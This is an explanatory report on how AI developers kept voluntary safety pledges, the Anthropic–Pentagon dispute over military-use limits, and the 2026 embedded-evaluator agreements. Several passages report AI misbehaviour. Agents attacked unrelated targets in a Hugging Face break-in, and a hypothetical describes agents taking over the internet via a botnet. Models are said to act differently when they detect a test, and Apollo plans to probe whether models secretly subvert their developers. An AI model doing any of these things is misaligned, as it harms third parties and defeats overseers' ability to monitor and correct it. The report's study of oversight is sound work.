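The most thorough check of the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 smaller ones and gave each company one point for each one it could show it had kept. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. For promises about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

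Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Both had studied the text closely, and they disagreed mainly because the promises were so vague. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

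| Promise | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Companies did best on the promises that suited them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. All sixteen belonged to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to give the government nonpublic information. None earned the point for helping ordinary citizens understand the technology.

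The 92% for labelling is misleading because half the companies received full marks for having no flagship model that produced images or sound to label. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any of the promises.

### How Anthropic scored on protecting its weights

The promise to protect model weights had the lowest average score and is the clearest example of how the scoring works. Wang and colleagues divided the promise into three parts.

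| Part of the promise | Anthropic's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | 1 | Anthropic described controls designed to protect the weights, such as requiring two people to approve access |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Its safety framework mentions one |
| Limit access to staff whose jobs require it | 0 | Its framework describes tools for managing access, but doesn't say that they restrict access to the weights |

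Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%, level with OpenAI and Microsoft. The zero for the third point does not show that every Anthropic employee could open the weights. The company may have restricted access tightly without saying so publicly, and it has a security reason not to publish much about its defences. Adding one sentence to its framework could have raised its score for this promise to 100%, and its total to 25 points out of 30, the same as OpenAI's, without changing anyone's access.

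The third part was hard to score consistently. Cohere says it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, but the researchers didn't give it the point because infrastructure is not the same as weights. They gave Google the point for limiting access to necessary personnel, though they didn't mention weights in explaining that score either.

Some of the zeros are very weak evidence that a company broke its promise. Meta received none of the three points, but the study scored it on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already made public. Palantir does not appear to build frontier models. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in its summary and 23% in its table, only because the first figure gives Palantir zero and the second gives it full marks by default.

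Relying on public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research by citing its safety framework, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the study's cut-off. Within days of the breakup, the press reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, but the study could not use press reports. The researchers also chose to credit companies for helpful steps even if other actions by those companies contradicted them. They acknowledge these limits, and their main criticism is that companies made public promises without saying how they were keeping them.

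Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the seven original signatories about their progress, for the first anniversary of the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The two studies broadly agree, but both depend on what companies choose to say, because neither could inspect servers or interview security staff.

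### Who met the Seoul deadline

A published framework is much easier to check than a security practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four months after the summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) still found only four companies whose frameworks met its definition.

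Most of the other companies waited until the last moment to publish their safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published in February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit. Naver had already done so in 2024. xAI produced a draft in time for the summit and said it would complete it within three months, but took six.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records.

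| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing of the kind | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

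Eight signatories had therefore missed a simple deadline by ten months. Some had a partial excuse. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and was no longer trying to build the most capable models. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), however, were still releasing new models. Neither had published a full framework by June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, and neither faced any consequences.

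### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the text of all twelve frameworks. Every one describes safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

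At Seoul the companies promised to stop both development and release if they could not control the risk. By METR's count, only six of the twelve frameworks set conditions for both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI describe when they would halt a release but not development, Magic and Nvidia do the reverse, and Cohere describes neither.

METR records whether a topic appears in a company's framework, not whether the company has bound itself. For example, METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI wrote in its framework that it "may utilize" these thresholds, which leaves it free to ignore them.

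Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk, tried to measure this difference in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. In the paper's original version, the twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

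Low scores may be natural in such a young field, as the paper acknowledges, and it may be unfair to hold a two-year-old practice to the standards of nuclear engineering. The more damaging finding is that the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, almost anything it does will comply.

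### The grades of July 2026

The most recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average grades but not the individual ones, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

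| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

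None of the four had to withdraw from the Seoul commitments to do this. The commitments require a company to stop when risk becomes intolerable, but each company defines that threshold in its own framework and can loosen it without asking the other signatories. A company could argue, for instance, that a dangerous model becomes tolerable once a rival has released a similar one.

The grades do not track this well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C+. The grade rose to a B- after Anthropic removed its main promise to pause. The experts criticised the removal and urged Anthropic to reverse it, but they also praised the new framework's detail and its commitment to outside audits. That is a defensible judgement about a document, but it means that a company can improve its grade in the same period in which it drops its most important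 promise.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Both sets of commitments include promises to tell the public about safety, and Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested those promises. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and described it as the company's most intelligent yet. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limits and safety tests.

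Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. After criticism, it published a short card in mid-April, which outside experts said lacked detail, and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google did not declare the model generally available until June, so both cards were early by its own standard.

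In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting all its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also confirmed to TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March.

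The dispute depends on what counts as a release. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish reports on significant new models they release to the public, and members of the public were using Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day. If labeling a model "experimental" suspends that duty, a company can delay its report indefinitely while millions of people use the model. Google's critics therefore have the better argument on the White House promise. Their case is weaker on the Seoul commitments, which call for transparency but set no deadline. Google did publish its report after a delay of a few weeks, which is less serious than never publishing one.

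A scoring system like Wang's would not have captured any of this, because it gives a company the same point for reporting its safety tests five weeks late as for reporting them on time.

### Promises to do what companies already did

None of these studies shows whether the pledges changed anything. When the first companies promised red-teaming in July 2023, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did it. OpenAI launched its programme of rewards for reporting flaws in April 2023, three months before it promised the White House that it would have one. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence from the start of that year, so they gave OpenAI points for a programme that predated its promise.

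Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. These gaps may reflect existing differences between the companies rather than any effect of signing early or joining the forum. The White House approached the leading developers first, and those companies already had more safety staff and more to publish. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

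The rush of February 2025 is better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Five companies without a framework all published one within days of the deadline, and it is hard to see why they would have chosen that week without the pledge. Some of the new frameworks had real content. Meta, for example, said in its framework that it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. The pledge therefore changed what companies published. This does not show whether it changed how they trained or released their models, and Meta is one of the four companies that have since weakened their positions on pausing.

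Later improvements are harder to credit to the Seoul commitments, because the law now covers part of what developers promised there. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice includes a similar provision. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to the legal deadlines.

### What the chemical industry's pledge achieved

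Voluntary pledges in other industries are old enough to test properly. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and at the end of the decade their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt. At first the programme had no outside inspectors and no serious penalties.

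Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two business school researchers, examined its results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had an advantage over anyone studying AI, because American law required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released every year, whether or not the owner had joined the programme. That gave them the same information about members and non-members from 1987 to 1996.

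King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They needed this estimate because a large solvent plant will always emit more than a small soap factory. They measured how far each plant was above or below its estimate and tracked how this gap changed from year to year for members and non-members.

Suppose a member's plant would normally emit 100 units of pollution but emits 130. Two years later the industry is cleaner, so a similar plant would normally emit 80, and this one emits 120. The owner can truthfully announce a cut of 10 units. But the plant has gone from 30% above the norm to 50% above, so it has fallen further behind the plants of companies that may have promised nothing.

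King and Lenox found a similar pattern across the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and on the main measure they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties, which lets poor performers share in the programme's good reputation while doing little to earn it.

The study can't rule out that Responsible Care helped the whole industry. If non-members copied its codes, they would have become cleaner too, and comparing them with members would not reveal the benefit. Members may also have faced harder problems than non-members. But the result is a strong reason not to judge a pledge by how many companies sign it or how much conditions improve afterward.

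AI has no equivalent of those emissions reports, and almost every leading Western developer has signed, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with. The July 2026 index allows one rough comparison. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba Cloud did not, though both are Chinese companies that build large models under the same national rules. Future of Life Institute experts gave Z.ai 0.88 points out of a possible 4.3 and Alibaba 0.87, graded their safety frameworks the same, and attributed both results largely to Chinese regulation. One pair of companies can't settle the question, but in this case signing seems to have made no difference.

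## Anthropic's limits on military use and the dispute with the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its main promise to pause. Two days later it refused to remove two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, although the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had threatened to label the company a security risk. By late 2026 Anthropic had lost most of its work for the Department and one of two court cases, but it still had both limits.

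### What Anthropic's terms excluded

Anthropic had been willing to do military work. In its statement of 26 February, it said it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic objected to only two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Its published usage policy also prohibits both.

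A company can usually rewrite its safety framework alone, but both the company and the customer must agree to change a contractual limit. The limit restricts the customer, who accepts it to get the product. The company can stop providing service or sue if the customer breaks the term, and it can refuse to sell if the customer wants the term removed.

Anthropic could also have agreed to drop the limits, and nobody outside the deal could have stopped it. The Americans protected by the surveillance limit are not parties to the contract and might never have learned of the change. Anthropic would also have trouble noticing a breach on a classified network, where it depends largely on what the customer tells it.

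### The demand and the refusal

After months of negotiation, the Department said it would buy only from AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree or risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million. The Department also threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Anthropic said no American company had ever received, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply goods for national defence. These two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

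Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. It said that such weapons could not match the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards "don't exist today". The company could therefore change its position if the technology improves.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance is harder to meet, because some surveillance of Americans is already lawful or arguably so. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) gives an example from 2021, when the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that its analysts had searched commercially bought location data from Americans' phones without a warrant in five investigations over two and a half years. The article also cites Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's defence ministry, who argues that surveillance used to be limited by the number of people a state could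 pay to read what it collected. A capable model could combine location, video and financial records on millions of people. If the law allows an analyst to search bought data by hand, a promise of "lawful use" may not stop the government from using a model to search everyone's.

The Department worried that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. It also rejected the idea that a supplier could decide which lawful uses to allow.

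| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the Department's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes formal determinations under two separate laws |
| 5 March | The Department formally notifies Anthropic |
| March | Anthropic challenges the determinations in two courts |
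| 27 August | A federal judge in California strikes down one of them |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth's announcement on X suggested that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, pointed out that the official notice was much narrower, covering only work on the Department's contracts, though he still thought it illegal. A company that makes radar for the military might have to stop using Claude to write the radar's software, but could keep using it for civilian customers.

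### Two laws and two rulings

The two determinations rest on laws that define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

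Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first in San Francisco. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In her view, the government had punished the company for public speech protected by the First Amendment. She permanently barred the Department from enforcing that designation.

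The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under FASCSA by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and did not require hostile intent. As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's warning that one possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge, Henderson, thought that FASCSA did require malicious intent.

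Some of this evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Department had also failed to give Anthropic the advance notice the law required, but the majority called this a harmless error.

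The rulings also differ on why the Department acted. Lin found that the Department wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, supported the second explanation in a November interview with CNBC, saying Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do".

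That explains why the Department would stop buying from Anthropic, but the label is harder to explain that way, because a dissatisfied customer can switch suppliers. The Department's best answer is that cancelling its own contract would have left Claude in products it bought from other companies, and the majority accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier's safety limit can count as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Another developer that sets similar limits now risks losing business with military contractors as well as with the military.

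Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supports a rehearing. A Trump-aligned think tank opposes it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

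The government's opposition of 18 November is the last reported step in the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear cases. Unless the court intervenes, the FASCSA exclusion stays in force, while Lin's injunction continues to block the other designation.

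### Whether a supplier should decide

The government's argument has a democratic basis, since voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, while Anthropic is unelected. If every supplier could exclude the lawful uses it disliked, a commander would have to check the terms of dozens of companies before acting. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a narrower version of this argument, which Michael gave to CNBC. He said the military's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to it.

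Michael also described Anthropic's limits as wider than the company does, saying its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development in general. If he is right, the military had a much stronger complaint than if there were only two narrow exceptions. But Anthropic has said repeatedly that it supports every other lawful national security use, and the Department was already using Claude to plan operations.

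Dario Amodei replied to the broader argument on 5 March. He agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said that Anthropic's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The line between the two is less clear in practice. If Claude picks targets for a group of drones and an officer has two seconds to approve each one, somebody has to decide whether that weapon is fully autonomous. If Anthropic decides, it comes close to making an operational decision. The company faced this problem when it warned that a potential operation would violate its terms.

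A better reply is that refusing to sell something is not a veto over its use. The military can buy another model or build its own, and Congress can pass a law if it wants companies to have no choice. This reply would be weak if only one company could supply what the military needed, and in February the Department did depend heavily on Anthropic. By mid-June, however, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's refusal had caused it some delay and inconvenience but had not left it without AI.

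Critics also doubt that "lawful" is much of a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that this Department has ignored the law and can't be expected to follow it carefully in future. The concern applies even if officials act in good faith, because the government's own lawyers make the first decision about what is lawful, and a court may never review that decision if the programme is classified.

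### What competitors agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Trump's order. *Mantic Monday*, a newsletter post on prediction markets, called it "substantially similar" to the contract Anthropic had wanted. If so, the Department's claim that it could not work under such terms looks weak. But the Department had also said it would sign only with companies that accepted any lawful use. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's contract allowed any lawful use and also listed restrictions already found in law. Those restrictions would resemble Anthropic's exceptions but still allow any legal surveillance.

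Google DeepMind also made a deal with the Pentagon, which led the research scientist Alex Turner to resign. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of two uses, but the Department could still seek models for those uses from its competitors.

### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was equal to about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The label's effect on business with other customers could be much larger. Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* includes a claim that businesses had stopped work on projects with Anthropic because of it.

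In its prospectus, Anthropic says that keeping the limits has cost it revenue. It also warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. These warnings are about what could happen and don't show how much Anthropic has already lost.

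Anthropic's total sales show no obvious damage from the dispute, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers that quarter's growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he attributes it mainly to competition and to customers' dislike of some models. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but the difference can't be measured from total revenue. Its founders wrote in the prospectus that they still work with federal agencies, so it did not lose all its government work.

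The dispute continued after Anthropic went public. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, the company's second day of trading, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk. Its shares had closed at $97.17 the day before, and in premarket trading they fell to about $83.46, close to the offer price of $83. They were already falling when he spoke, so his remarks can't account for the whole drop.

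### Claude in the Iran war

The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Hegseth had said the government would keep using Anthropic's products for six months, and the Department later worked towards a deadline of 30 September. No public evidence shows that the military used Claude in Iran for either excluded purpose. Anthropic had not objected to military work in general, so it could keep both limits while the military used its model in a war.

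*Mantic Monday* described the six months as a contradiction, because the government was relying on a product it had called a security risk. The Department could answer that it needed time to replace a system its staff used every day. That answer is reasonable for routine work but harder to reconcile with the claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic the required notice. By November, Michael was saying the Department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

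### Why Anthropic held firm

Anthropic may have defended its military limits on principle. It had given up money for political reasons before, and says it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But it dropped the pause promise in the same week that it defended the limits, so a general determination to keep its word can't be the whole explanation.

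The two promises carried different commercial risks. A long pause would have let competitors overtake Anthropic in its main business, while refusing the Pentagon endangered a small part of its revenue, at least until the government extended the penalty to contractors. Anthropic knew of that threat when it refused, but it had reason to think the courts would protect it. Soon afterwards, prediction markets put the designation's chance of surviving at about 28%.

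Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and once the argument was public, giving in would have weakened that reputation with customers and recruits. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, a business newsletter's collection of articles on the dispute, offers the less flattering explanation that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license" to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

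Staff opinion may have been another reason for the decision. Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, and Anthropic recruits many people who worry about how others will use AI. But there is little public evidence of what Anthropic's employees wanted in February or whether they influenced the decision.

The dispute did not test the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because Anthropic's managers wanted to keep the limits. If they had chosen to accept the Pentagon's terms, the trustees would have had at most three days to persuade the board to reject them, between the end of the pause promise and Hegseth's deadline.

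## The pledges of September 2026 on outside evaluators and self-policing

In September 2026 several frontier developers promised to let outsiders check their safety work. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House, each promising to work with an external auditor. These pledges went further than the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, which had appointed nobody to check compliance. By December evaluators were at work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations on weaker terms.

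### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which was speeding up progress across the industry. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

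Pressure had also been building inside the industry. In July, employees had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to when he introduced his plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made safety a mainstream concern, and that a slowdown looked feasible because two American companies were well ahead of everyone else.

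Amodei was not proposing to stop training. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The team verifies that the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models.
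- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. It did not promise to slow down by itself, although slowing down was the essay's main demand. Amodei wrote that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products.

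Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow frontier development alone. He also reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A month earlier, Amodei had written that developers should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two documents are consistent if every developer slows down together, but Anthropic has told investors that it expects to keep up if even one refuses.

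Sam Altman agreed on the day the essay appeared that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also take evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy for xAI. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts. The parts of the plan that depend on governments were therefore unlikely to start soon, although the United States and China did agree that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

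### What an evaluator needs

Suppose an outside assessor suspects that a developer's monitoring system misses some of what its AI agents do. To find out, she needs access to the system's code, its logs and the engineers who built it. With only a summary written by the company, she will mostly learn what the company already knows.

The outside evaluator also needs independence. If the developer picks her, pays her and decides whether to invite her back, she could lose the next job over a harsh report. She must be free to publish, or customers, regulators and competitors may never hear what she found. Someone must also be obliged to act on her findings, because a company can survive an embarrassing report and leave the monitoring system as it was unless a board, a regulator or a court makes it respond.

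Anthropic's own list of conditions is similar. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise is a sensible addition, because an evaluator has to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model only pretended to behave well. The important difference is that Anthropic's list doesn't require anyone to act on the findings.

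Anthropic has good reason to want outside evaluators. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, credits the company with writing careful rules and explaining its decisions, but considers monitoring its weak point. He cites warnings in the company's prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. He also notes that in five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew what was wrong well before outsiders did.

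### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator within weeks of the essay. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would place staff inside the company to test its models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and that details were "still being worked out". Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and it is now investing alongside the company it will assess. The arrangement gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if its staff are scrupulous.

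The agreement with METR, the non-profit that also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

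METR had to argue for these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. Amodei's public commitment probably strengthened METR's position, since by then Anthropic needed a credible evaluator to agree.

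Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, the only organisation in the highest of the company's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under these lowest-tier terms to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. A company could truthfully say that it has several outside evaluators even if most of them need its approval to publish.

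Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

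More staff would solve Krell's problem. The more serious flaw in comparing METR to bank examiners is that examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone at Anthropic or in government responds.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and welcomes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Those resources include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

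Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

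A false answer to any of these questions would matter a great deal. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

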